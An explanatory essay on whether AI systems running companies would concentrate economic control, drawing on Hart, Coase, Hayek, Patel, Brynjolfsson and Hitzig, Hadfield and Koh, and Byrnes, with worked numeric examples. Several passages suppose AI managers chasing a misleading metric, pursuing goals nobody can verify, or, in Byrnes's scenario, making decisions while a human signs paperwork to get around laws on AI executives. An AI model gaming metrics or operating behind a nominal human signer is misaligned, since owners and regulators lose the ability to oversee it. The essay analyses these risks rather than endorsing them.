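# Whether AI systems that run companies better than people would concentrate economic control, and what evidence would show it

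## What it means for an AI to run a company, and for economic control to be concentrated

Companies have long used software to advise their managers, but in 2026 a few small ventures put an AI system in charge. If such systems came to earn more than human managers do, investors would probably notice, and money might flow to the companies that build the systems and to the firms that hand over control to them. The power to decide what factories, shops and data centres do might then pass to a small number of people. It might instead spread, if every firm could rent the same skill, or people might lose it altogether. Part of the disagreement arises because "running" a company and "concentration" can each mean several things.

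### Who makes the decisions

In an AI-assisted firm, AI systems advise or carry out tasks, but people make the consequential decisions about strategy, prices, hiring and capital spending. In an AI-run firm, an AI system makes those decisions and people do not routinely change them. A company whose software writes all its code and answers all its customers is still AI-assisted if a person decides what to sell and for how much.

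Meta would count as AI-assisted by this test, because Mark Zuckerberg is still its chief executive. He is developing an AI agent to streamline his work, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть довірити ШІ керування реальною компанією* (2026).

Andon Market, a gift shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, is an AI-run firm. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that its owners gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It also handles hiring and deals with suppliers, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, describes its businesses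 as having zero human "decision-makers", though people still greet the shop's customers and restock its shelves.

Some firms will fall between the two. The startup Skyfall AI plans to buy a company and give an AI the authority to run it, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). InternetUA puts the purchase at $1 million and describes an AI that takes over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations while the human role shrinks in stages. The override rate, the share of an AI system's consequential decisions that people reverse or change, helps show when such a firm stops being AI-assisted. If people reverse 40 decisions in 100, they are still running the company, but if they reverse only one, they mostly are not. A low rate can be ambiguous, because a manager who approves everything without checking produces the same figure as one who checks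 each decision and agrees.

An owner might let an AI make the final decision if it corrects more errors, relative to those it introduces, than a person does. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by the economist Zhong in which several decision-makers handle the same choice in turn. Each may correct an existing error or introduce a new one. The best order depends on a single score, the probability of correcting an error divided by the probability of introducing one, and whoever scores highest should go last. Suppose a human manager corrects 30% of errors and introduces one 5% of the time, for a score of 6. An AI that corrects 40% but introduces one 10% of the time scores 4, so the person should decide last. If the AI introduced errors only 4% of the time, its score would be 10 and it should decide last. The model covers only yes-or-no choices with a known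 right answer, and a business decision such as whether to open a second shop is less clear-cut. In September 2025, Hadfield and Koh thought the final decision-makers were still likely to be human, but did not consider this inevitable.

### Owning a company and controlling it

In most large companies, the shareholders who own the company do not manage it. They elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss her. The chief executive decides most of what the firm does. Economic control, the power to decide how a firm uses its productive assets, can therefore be separate from ownership.

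Ownership still matters because no contract covers everything that might happen, as Hart (2017) explains in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*. Somebody must have the right to decide whatever contracts and law leave undecided about an asset. Hart calls this the residual control right, and in his account, owning an asset means holding that right.

His example is a power company that builds a plant next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter because high-ash coal is cheap to dig but expensive to burn, and the contract doesn't mention ash. The mine's owner may supply high-ash coal or demand a high price for switching, because the plant has no other mine nearby. If the company had bought the mine at the start, it could order the mine's manager to dig the cleaner coal and replace her if she refused.

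But Hart adds that the purchase would be worth little if the mine's manager were indispensable, because she could then demand a huge raise for obeying. This matters a great deal when the manager is an AI system that the firm rents. A firm that has rebuilt its operations around one model from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) is in the same position as the plant beside the only mine. The developer can change the price or retire the model, and no contract will cover every case. An open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it, reduces this dependence because the firm can keep using its own copy.

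Hart later moved away from this theory after a technical critique by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, as a VoxEU column recounts. The concept is still useful for identifying who makes the final decision.

Control can also depend on a company's results. Hart cites research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg on venture capital contracts, in which investors may gain control of the board if earnings fall below a set level, while founders keep or regain control if the company does well. An owner could employ an AI manager on similar terms, letting it make every decision as long as profits stay above a set minimum. The firm would then be AI-run even though the owner kept the residual control rights throughout. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of the coming years, describes many companies roughly like this, with a human board, some human employees, and effectively no humans in management.

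Andon Market is a small example of the same split. Luna, an AI, controls the shop's stock and prices, but people have the right to close it. Luna is not the legal owner, although the shop's website calls it the "Owner" and the business "AI-owned". Fortune reported that Andon Labs formally employs the staff, and *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) points out that under existing rules an AI cannot establish a corporation without legal persons to oversee its management.

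### Returns and market shares

Return on invested capital, which is a firm's operating profit after tax divided by the capital that investors have put into it, is a better measure of whether an AI manages well than revenue growth. Skyfall's target is to double revenue in six months, but a firm can do that and still become a worse investment, for instance by spending heavily on advertising.

The management premium is the extra yearly return that a firm earns because an AI manages it, after the cost of computing. Suppose a hypothetical firm has $10 million of invested capital and earns a profit of $1 million a year under human managers, a return of 10%. An AI system takes over, and yearly profit rises to $1.5 million before any payment for the system. If the computing costs $100,000 a year, the management premium is $400,000, or 4 percentage points.

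The developer may share the $400,000 premium with the firm, its customers and its suppliers. The fraction that goes to the developer is the capture share. If the developer charges $300,000 for the system, it keeps $200,000 after paying for computing, so the capture share is one half. The firm then reports a profit of $1.2 million and a return of 12%, and an investor reading its accounts sees only half the improvement. If the capture share were 100%, the firm would report no more profit than it did when people ran it, and the whole gain would appear in the developer's accounts.

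The usual measure of concentration in market shares is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. It runs from near 0, for a market of many small firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20, which produce an HHI of 2,600. If the two smaller firms merged, the HHI would rise to 3,400.

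30² + 30² + 20² + 20² = 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600

30² + 30² + 40² = 900 + 900 + 1,600 = 3,400

US authorities generally regard a market scoring between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They presume that a merger adding more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market is likely to increase market power, and this merger adds 800.

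The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration in one market at a time. A conglomerate with 5% of the sales in each of fifty industries would be enormous but would add only 25 points to each industry's HHI.

### Four kinds of concentration

People who worry about concentration may mean that few firms sell a product, that few frontier developers supply the AI, that few people own the capital, or that AI systems rather than people hold control. Any one of these kinds of concentration can increase while the others do not change.

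Suppose a city has 100 bakeries, each with a different owner and 1% of the bread market. The HHI is 100. If every owner then lets a model from the same developer set prices and handle hiring, the HHI for bread is still 100, and the same 100 people still own the bakeries. But the same calculation for the developers whose systems set the price of bread gives 10,000. If the owners stop overriding the model, control by AI systems has risen too. If each owner instead ran their own copy of an open-weight model, AI could have just as much control, but no developer could raise the fee or cut off the service.

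Or suppose one company buys all the bakeries. The HHI rises to 10,000, but if pension funds with millions of members hold the company's shares, ownership of capital may be no more concentrated than before. A company's size alone is even weaker evidence of concentrated control. Hadfield and Koh note that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers.

Ownership can also become more concentrated without a merger or a leading developer. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, expects automation by default to send less money to workers and more to the owners of capital. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly anything a person can) warns that AI that replaces labour would entrench whoever is already powerful. It counts factories and data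 centres as capital, along with money. In that world, people who live on wages would fall behind the owners of capital even if hundreds of firms competed fiercely.

Finally, AI systems can gain more control over a company while its shareholders stay the same. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raises this possibility in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Marginal Revolution quoted it in *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (January 2025). Patel writes that AI managers would know everything about the company, while outside shareholders would know about as much as they do today, "i.e. roughly nothing".

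Discussions of AI risk often don't distinguish between control by AI developers and control by owners of capital. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes both in its definition of the risk, which is a concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those with access to powerful AI or ownership of it. One remark in the study describes it as fairly conclusive evidence of this concentration that ten companies, now mainly AI companies, make up 38% of the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. That figure is a share of stock-market value, and it doesn't show how many people own the shares or whether customers of any of the ten could go elsewhere.

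Counting developers also has limits. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) looks beyond the models to computing power, cloud services, data and distribution. It examines whether users could leave in practice, since a rival product may exist but be out of reach. The power plant had the same problem, because other mines existed but were too far away.

### The argument in five links

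The claim that AI-run firms would concentrate economic control is a chain of five claims.

1. AI systems manage companies better than people do, so the management premium is positive.
2. The better returns become visible to investors.
3. Visible returns draw investment to frontier AI.
4. AI-run firms grow at the expense of other firms.
5. Economic control ends in few hands.

Each link in the argument can fail even if the others hold. Even if the premium is large, investors have little reason to fund frontier developers if the capture share is near zero. AI-run firms may gain no advantage over rivals that can rent the same system the next month. "Few hands" could also refer to developers, shareholders or board members.

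Patel accepts links 1 and 4. He expects companies staffed and managed entirely by AI to grow and improve at unprecedented speed, mainly because a firm can copy an AI but not a person, though he is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right. He does not predict a single giant firm, arguing that a company that grows too large risks losing touch with what the market rewards. *A plausible AI economic scenario* accepts links 4 and 5. It describes perhaps 10 to 20 firms driving most new growth in each major region of the world and needing remarkably few employees.

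80,000 Hours also takes link 5 seriously, but for different reasons. It worries about small groups with large AI workforces, and about a developer that automates its own research and gets far ahead of everyone else, with political power following economic power. This worry doesn't depend on investors comparing the returns of AI-run and human-run firms, so it would remain even if links 2 and 3 were false. 80,000 Hours also gives reasons why power might stay spread out, including continued competition between developers and laws that redistribute the gains. It notes that no company today earns as much as 1% of world output.

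People who expect competition to spread the gains can accept the first three links and reject the fourth or fifth. They think the premium is real, but that rivals will adopt the same systems and customers will get most of it through lower prices. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, sees a good chance that, as things stand, the returns will go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. But it calls this a hard economic question that depends on how strongly buyers and sellers in several markets respond to prices. The paper also considers a future in which AIs control a large part of the economy. Anyone who expects that outcome can accept links 1 to 4 and object only to the word "hands".

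Others doubt link 1, and some results so far support them. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Andon Labs had three of the newest AI models run 15 real businesses without human help, and that all 15 lost money. But most human founders would also have lost money after 77 hours.

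## Why AI-run firms might outgrow human-run ones

A company can be well managed and still stay small. An excellent restaurant, for example, may stay at one site for decades because its owner can't be in two kitchens at once. AI-run firms will grow at the expense of others only if AI removes some of the limits that keep well-managed firms small.

### What limits the size of a firm

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist when prices can already coordinate buyers and sellers. His answer was that using the market has costs. A bakery that needs deliveries could hire a driver on the open market every morning, but it would have to spend time finding out the going price and negotiating a contract for each trip. If the bakery employs a driver instead, one contract replaces many, and the driver agrees to follow orders within certain limits.

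Organising work inside a firm also has a cost, which tends to rise as the firm grows. An owner with more to oversee makes more mistakes about where people and equipment would be most useful, especially if the work is varied or spread over many places. So a firm expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or having another firm organise it.

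Suppose a chain of bakeries can buy a delivery for $12, including the time spent finding a driver. Organising its first delivery in-house costs $6, but every thousand deliveries add $1 to the cost of the next one, because the dispatcher has more to keep track of. The chain will organise 6,000 deliveries itself and buy the rest. If an AI dispatcher halved that increase, the chain would organise 12,000.

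Coase expected any improvement in managerial technique to make firms larger, and an AI that manages better than people would be a big one. But he added in a footnote that most inventions also change the cost of using the market. The telephone makes it easier to supervise a distant branch, but also to ring a supplier, and firms will shrink if the second effect is stronger. If AI also cut the price of an outside delivery from $12 to $9, the bakery chain would go back to organising 6,000 deliveries itself.

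AI will probably make markets easier to use. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. The case for larger AI-run firms therefore depends on AI helping more inside firms than between them.

### Copying, merging and scaling managers

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel gives several reasons why AI-run firms might outgrow human-run ones, though he has only 25% confidence in the overall picture. His argument is about what AI workers and managers could do together because they are digital, and it would hold even if none of them were smarter than a talented person.

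A company can employ an outstanding engineer only once, but it could run as many copies of an equally good AI as it had computers for. Each copy would have the same skills, judgement and tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words). The company could also copy a whole team that had worked well together. Because the cost of training is spread over all the copies, it could afford to train each one far more deeply than any person. A $10 million course would be far too expensive for one branch manager, but for 10,000 copies it would come to $1,000 each.

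The effect on management might be even larger. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, so Patel imagines an AI version of him whose copies replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, plan every product and answer every customer. In Coase's terms, the cost of organising one more transaction would stop rising, because another manager would cost only the computing it used.

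Patel also expects the copies to share the company's aims, so nobody has to watch for employees pursuing their own. That seems optimistic. Hadfield and Koh compare specifying an AI's goals to writing a contract, which always leaves something out, and conclude that we can't be sure what such agents are optimising. They also warn that copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. If 30,000 human managers misjudge demand, some will order too much and others too little, so many of the errors will cancel, whereas 30,000 copies may all order too much. Hadfield and Koh cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse.

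Patel uses the term "merging" for the flow of the copies' experience back to the centre. Tesla's driving software learns from millions of drivers, and a central AI might learn similarly from every customer conversation and engineering decision in the firm. The copies could send it summaries, or engineers could write what the copies had learned directly into its parameters. This would weaken Coase's second limit on size, the growing number of mistakes, because the centre would learn more as the firm grew. Human chief executives depend on filtered reports, and the filtering usually gets worse as a company adds layers of management.

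A company could also pay for more AI analysis of its most important decisions. Patel suggests that Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for its central AI, which could, for instance, simulate how regulators would respond if Google bought eBay.

Using AI to plan strategy favours large firms, because working out a strategy costs about the same however much capital it is applied to. If $1 million of computing a year finds improvements worth one percentage point of return on capital, a firm with $10 million of capital would gain $100,000 and lose $900,000 overall. A firm with $1 billion would gain $10 million and come out $9 million ahead. The large firm would have this advantage even if both rented the same model at the same price.

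Copying alone gives no such advantage, since a rival could rent the same copies. Patel accepts this in a footnote, where he expects intellectual property to become a firm's main protection. General Motors could copy the skills of Tesla's engineers, but it would still lack Tesla's driving model and the millions of hours of driving it was trained on.

### Why good companies fail to replicate

Some companies stay much better run than their competitors for years but rarely take over whole industries. The writer Gwern Branwen asks why in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, which Patel quotes at length. Branwen argues that if companies evolved as bacteria do, every business today would descend from some hyper-efficient company of 50 years ago.

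He answers that evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and that companies have only the first two. They differ from one another, and the bad ones go bankrupt. But when a successful company sets up a new division, the division may be nothing like the parent, because the parent consists of people and their habits. The parent itself may also change as its founders leave.

Suppose half the firms in an industry earn a return of 14% and half earn 6%, so the average is 10%. The worse half close, and two successors replace each of the better ones. If the successors are perfect copies, the average rises to 14%. If they inherit half of their parents' advantage, it rises to 12%, and if they inherit none of it, the average stays at 10% despite all the bankruptcies. The Price equation, which Branwen cites from evolutionary biology, separates the two effects:

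change in average return = gain from selection − loss from imperfect copying

perfect copies: 4 − 0 = 4 points

half the advantage inherited: 4 − 2 = 2 points

none inherited: 4 − 4 = 0 points

Patel argues that an AI-run firm could be copied with almost no loss. Investors can't start 100 hardware companies, each with $100 million and its own Elon Musk, but they could do it with an AI that had the same talents. They could then copy whichever companies did best. If he is right, AI-run firms would improve from one generation to the next, which human-run firms hardly do. But only the software part of a company could be copied this way. A new copy of a shop would still need its own lease, human staff and customer goodwill.

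*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes how Mrs. Fields Cookies copied some of its management with much simpler software in the 1980s. A system at headquarters used live forecasts of customer numbers to send each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder.

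### A headquarters and two cafés

Shop managers may stop caring how well the shop does if they no longer make its decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig weigh this risk against the benefits of central control in a mathematical model. Their model builds on the theory of ownership that Hart explained with his example of a power plant and a coal mine.

The model has two local managers and a headquarters, which could be two café managers and the central office of their franchise. First, the three agree on who will own the cafés. Then each puts in effort that no contract can cover, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Each further bit of effort is harder than the last, so they stop when the extra reward no longer justifies it. Finally, they divide what the business has earned.

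Headquarters and the two managers divide the business's earnings by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each party the average of what it would add if the parties joined one at a time, in every possible order. Three parties can join in six orders. In three of them, a given manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can earn alone, because in the model the two managers can't work together without headquarters. In one order she joins right after headquarters and adds what the pair can earn. In the other two she joins last and adds her contribution to the complete business. So her reward for extra effort is one half of what the effort produces when she works alone, plus one sixth of what it produces when she works with headquarters only, plus one third of what it produces when all three work together.

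Ownership matters because it determines what she can do alone or in a pair. Two numbers describe this:

- The coordination multiplier, λ (lambda), is how many times more valuable someone's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together and not just one. It is at least 1.
- Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the fraction of the value of her effort that a manager could produce with her own café and no headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

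Let v be what her extra effort produces when she works with headquarters and one café, and let V be what it produces when all three parties work together. If headquarters owns both cafés, she can earn nothing alone, but the pair has both cafés to work with. If she owns her café, the pair has only that one, but she has something to fall back on. Her reward for extra effort is then:

headquarters owns both cafés: V/3 + λv/6

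she owns her café: V/3 + v/6 + αv/2

The V/3 is the same in both cases, so she works harder under central ownership if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying by 6 gives the condition:

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could produce a fifth of the value without headquarters, α is 0.2 and λ must exceed 1.6, so joint direction has to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%. If v is $60, she earns $10 + $6 = $16 for the extra effort when she owns her café, on top of V/3. Under central ownership she earns $10 times λ, which is $20 if λ is 2 but only $13 if λ is 1.3. For a more independent manager, with an α of 0.8, the threshold would rise to 3.4.

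Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, because its effort is worth more in every pair and it could run both cafés alone if talks with the managers failed. So when λ is above 1 + 3α, all three parties invest more under central ownership. This makes the business better off, because each party receives only part of what its effort creates and would otherwise invest too little. Even below that threshold, such as when λ is 1.3, central ownership may still be better if the investment by headquarters is valuable enough to make up for less motivated managers.

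### Knowledge that stays in the shop

So far the model has assumed that headquarters can run a café as soon as it owns one. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) denied that central planners could do anything like this. He was arguing against economists who thought a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy. He replied that much of the knowledge that matters is about "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes his living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and an estate agent by knowing about temporary opportunities. Statistics lump different things together and lose these details, so Hayek concluded that the decisions must be left to the "man on the spot".

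Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add this to the model by giving each manager some local knowledge without which her café is worthless. At first they assume that she can't transfer it. If headquarters buys both cafés and then works with only one manager, the other café earns nothing, because the person who knows how to run it is missing. The coordination multiplier disappears from the pair's earnings, and headquarters can no longer earn anything alone. Its reward for extra effort is now the same whoever owns the cafés. But the manager still gains from owning hers:

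headquarters owns both cafés: V/3 + v/6

she owns her café: V/3 + v/6 + αv/2

With the numbers above, she gets V/3 plus $10 under central ownership and V/3 plus $16 under her own. Local ownership is better however large λ is, because headquarters can't get the gains from coordination without her.

If AI can turn her knowledge into data, headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, and the condition returns to λ > 1 + 3α. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think this is already happening. Software digitises old records, and models trained on transcripts of skilled employees pick up techniques that the employees couldn't have described. Machine learning also finds patterns that no person knew, for example in fraud. A shopkeeper may once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from its tills.

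The AI company Thinking Machines argues that central planning fails because productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", not because planners lack intelligence. If that is right, a centralised AI would face the same difficulty as a planning board. DBx (2026), a blogger who admires Hayek, quoted the company's view in July 2026 from a Wall Street Journal report.

The claims that knowledge is "fleeting" and "held privately" are the hardest for Brynjolfsson and Hitzig to answer. In their model, headquarters can acquire knowledge once and keep it. But Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change, and what a café manager knew in January may be useless by March. A chain would need new information continuously, which tills and cameras can provide about sales and queues but perhaps not about a regular customer's plan to move away. And a manager who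 realises that her knowledge is her main bargaining strength has good reason to keep it to herself. But an AI system that runs the café from the start has no such reason unless someone gives it one, and the chain already owns its records.

Transferring knowledge can also help the managers. If headquarters' own expertise becomes easy to copy, a local café could acquire it and stay independent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge this but still expect central ownership to prevail where λ is high and α is low.

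### How much a headquarters can take in

Even if all the knowledge reached headquarters, somebody would have to make sense of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite estimates that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information per second. They therefore extend the model to N managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their cafés. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when:

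λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

This equals 1 + 3α when there are two cafés and headquarters can handle both. With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, λ must exceed about 1.2 if headquarters can handle all 100, 2.4 if it can handle 50, and 12 if it can handle only ten.

The formula penalizes a headquarters with little capacity rather heavily, because it assumes that when headquarters owns a café but can't process it, headquarters and that café's manager, as a pair, earn nothing from extra effort. If such a café kept its ordinary value and missed only the gains from coordination, the threshold with ten processed cafés would be about 3. Under either assumption, more processing capacity makes central ownership more attractive.

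AI has greatly increased the capacity to process information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig noted in September 2025 that models could consider hundreds or even a couple of thousand pages at once and look up more facts in very large datasets.

An AI-assisted firm would benefit from this too, so the model is an argument for larger firms in general. The AI-run firm would outgrow the AI-assisted one only if human decision-making is the bottleneck. Suppose each of 100 cafés needs five consequential decisions a day about prices, staff and stock. A human executive who spent five minutes on each decision would need almost 42 hours a day. She could hire more executives, who would then have to coordinate with one another, or she could approve most of the AI's suggestions unread, in which case the AI would effectively run the firm. But if most of these decisions don't need to be made centrally every day,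 her firm loses little by keeping her in charge.

The model also assumes that managers need a reason to work hard, and AI managers may not. Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work, whereas developers could in principle design agents that don't shirk. If an AI café manager does its best whoever owns the café, local ownership produces no extra effort, and even a small gain from coordination would favour control by headquarters. Human-run rivals would still have to choose between motivated managers and central control. This is probably the strongest reason in the model to expect AI-run firms to outgrow others, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't draw this conclusion. They think that contracts between machines will also be incomplete, and that local AI agents may need residual control rights to act when something unforeseen happens.

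They also discuss other forces that could keep decisions local. In many settings, people still read faces and handle objects better than machines, and they often cope better with rare cases with little data. Distance matters even if AI makes every decision. A trading program next to the stock exchange can react sooner than one on another continent, and a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Small firms may do better in turbulent times, when reacting quickly to local information is especially valuable. Laws can block mergers, restrict data pooling or require a licensed professional to decide, and people may prefer a human judge or therapist.

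Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. That is plausible for rare cases and manual skills, but it doesn't follow for laws and preferences, which may well become stricter as AI takes over more decisions. In support, they also cite 2025 studies in which a single strong AI agent often did as well as a group. Those studies tested models now well out of date, and one agent matching several at a set task is weak evidence that one firm would beat several in a market.

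Slides that Hitzig and Brynjolfsson prepared for a September 2025 workshop list OpenAI among Hitzig's affiliations.

### Falling costs and wider scope

The café model explains only who should own a given set of assets. Hadfield and Koh suggest why a firm that is ahead would get further ahead, and why it would enter new industries.

The argument that AI-run firms might outgrow human-run ones starts from the idea that a firm whose costs fall as it produces more will tend to take over its market. AI agents generate data as they work, and a firm could use that data to improve them. Human managers also learn from experience and pass some of it on, but a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others immediately. Suppose two bookkeeping firms use AI agents, and each doubling of the accounts a firm has processed cuts its cost of processing the next one by 20%. If one firm has processed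 twice as many accounts as the other, its cost might be $80 per account while its rival's is $100. It can then charge $90, make a profit and win still more customers, while its rival would lose money at that price.

Whether this happens depends on how quickly the benefits of more data run out. Earlier research found diminishing returns when firms used data for prediction, but Hadfield and Koh argue that agents that learn by doing the work keep improving with amounts of data that would overwhelm a person. It also depends on who keeps the data. If a frontier developer trains its next model on the records of both bookkeeping firms, both firms' costs fall and neither gets ahead. The developer might then raise its price and take the gain through its capture share.

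AI could also help a firm run very different businesses. A system that has learned to negotiate with a café's suppliers may be able to do the same for a hardware shop, and AI may make it cheaper to keep unrelated capabilities within one company. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge their capabilities or split them up. In the model, an economy of many specialised firms changes suddenly into one of a few large firms operating in many industries as the cost of holding different capabilities together falls and different markets come to value similar ones.

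The change is sudden because a merger is worthwhile only once the gain exceeds the cost. If combining two firms would bring in $5 million a year but cost $6 million in extra management, the owners have no reason to merge. If AI gradually reduces the cost to $5.1 million, they still have no reason to. At $4.9 million the merger becomes profitable, as do all the others like it. Real mergers vary in their gains and costs, so the change would be less abrupt, but years of stable firm sizes would still be weak evidence that AI wasn't making larger firms cheaper to manage.

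Hadfield and Koh add that AI may speed up research and create new kinds of products. This could enlarge the firms that own the research systems, or give newcomers markets where no firm has a lead.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect AI to make many firms smaller. Their argument resembles one that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use for central control. If 50 businesses all deal directly with one another, they must maintain 1,225 relationships, but if each deals only with a hub, they need just 50. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's hub is a headquarters, while Klein and Wieczorek's is a shared technical standard through which a customer's AI could assemble work from dozens of small specialists. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as law or accounting. Customers used to buy complete products because combining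 the parts themselves was too much trouble, but AI agents can now do much of that work.

Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company that builds this kind of infrastructure, say their forecast holds only if the cost of checking a piece of work grows more slowly than the number of specialists involved in it. They expect smaller firms where knowledge changes quickly and customers can switch systems cheaply, and possibly larger ones where production needs a lot of capital. They also think control could become centralised again if a private company came to own the standard. Both sides therefore agree that AI makes a hub more useful, but they differ on whether one firm will own it.

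### Planning without a market price

As a firm grows, it can check fewer of its decisions against market prices. When a bakery buys flour from a mill, the price reflects what others would pay for the flour and what other mills would charge. Hayek described prices as a way to pass on information that nobody has in full. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why. A company that owned both the mill and the bakery, and traded no flour with others, would have to work out for itself what the flour was worth.

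Branwen describes this as two kinds of learning, one inside the other. Within a company, managers learn quickly from measures such as the number of daily users, but these may be misleading. Profit and loss test the company as a whole. That test is hard to cheat, but it is slow, and managers learn very little from it because they can't tell which of a billion decisions caused a bankruptcy. Branwen thinks a good system needs both kinds of learning. His example is game-playing agents from the AI company DeepMind, which learned within each match from points for capturing flags and attacking opponents. An agent could collect plenty of points while its team lost, so after each set of matches the researchers replaced the agents that lost with altered versions of those that won.

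An AI-run firm might stray further from its goals than a human-run one, because it would pursue a misleading measure more thoroughly. Suppose a chain judges its cafés by how many people join its loyalty scheme. Human managers would probably push the scheme for a while and then get bored. Thousands of copies of an AI might keep redesigning the menu, prices and opening hours to increase sign-ups, and the damage might not show in the accounts for a year.

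Patel accepts much of this, so he doesn't predict a single giant firm. But he thinks internal planning can beat the market in the short run. He also thinks the balance may shift towards much larger firms as companies become more like software, able to copy their successful parts exactly and see results sooner. A firm could also imitate the market internally by giving more capital and computing to its best-performing departments.

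This works better for departments that sell to the public than for those that sell only within the firm. A café that sells to the public has real profits, and headquarters can compare it with a hundred others. If a mill sells all its flour to the same company's bakeries, its profit depends on the internal price. It may look like the firm's best department at $1 a kilogram and its worst at 80 cents. The firm could find the right price by asking other mills for quotes or selling some of its flour outside, but only while other mills and bakeries exist. So Patel's reply is convincing for a chain with a thousand similar branches, but much less so for a conglomerate that supplies itself with nearly everything.

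The objection therefore applies more to how large AI-run firms could become than to their early growth. Human-run companies drift too, and a small AI-run firm trades enough with outsiders to notice its mistakes. The market may also be slow to correct a large firm that drifts. Branwen notes that a large corporation such as the retailer Sears can take decades to fail, and a huge, well-funded AI-run firm could keep better-run rivals out of its markets for much of that time.

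## How proven returns would draw investment to frontier AI

A firm that could run a thousand cafés from one headquarters would still have to pay for the cafés. It might take decades to become important if it could use only its own profits, but with investors' money it could grow as fast as it found cafés to buy. Links 2 and 3 of the argument are that investors see that AI managers earn more, and then pay for more AI.

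### A founder on every chip

In 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examined the reasons people give for thinking AIs won't eventually found and run almost all companies. He disagrees with those who believe the best humans will always be better at it. Building a company takes skill, he argues. Jeff Bezos built Amazon by deciding whom to hire, what to delegate and what to tell investors, and he did this far better than most people would. Human brains show that such skill is physically possible, and Byrnes sees no reason why a machine couldn't have more of it. An AI could also spend the equivalent of 240 hours a day on its business.

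His economic argument, like Patel's, depends on copying the AI and works even if the AI is no better than Bezos. Software with Bezos's abilities could run on every available chip. The copies' profits would buy more chips to run more copies, until billions were competing in every kind of business. AIs would then run almost all companies because they would vastly outnumber human founders.

Byrnes thinks it would make little difference that many people would rather stay in charge and ask an AI for advice, because it takes only one person to wonder why they should create one great business when they could create 100,000. He imagines a conglomerate called "Everything, Inc.", whose AIs start and run tens of thousands of ventures. One has robots building solar cells in the desert, another patents discoveries in biology, and a third gets permits for a petrol station in Hoboken, New Jersey. The owner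 spends the profits on chips for more AIs. He thinks laws against AI chief executives wouldn't stop this, because a human could sign the paperwork while the AI made the decisions. He calls the example a caricature and says the real process could be much more gradual and involve many companies.

Everything, Inc. doesn't need links 2 and 3. It pays for its own growth, and its owner has good reason to hide the returns, since publicity would attract imitators. Outside investors would only speed up that growth.

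The argument is weaker on how much later copies would earn. Suppose each copy costs $1 million a year to run, and the first finds a business that makes $50 million. Later copies will find smaller opportunities or take customers from earlier ones, and the owner will stop adding copies when the next would earn less than $1 million. Byrnes describes the copies as "viciously competing", and competition usually lowers profits. Much of the gain might go to the owners of the chips, electricity and land that the copies need.

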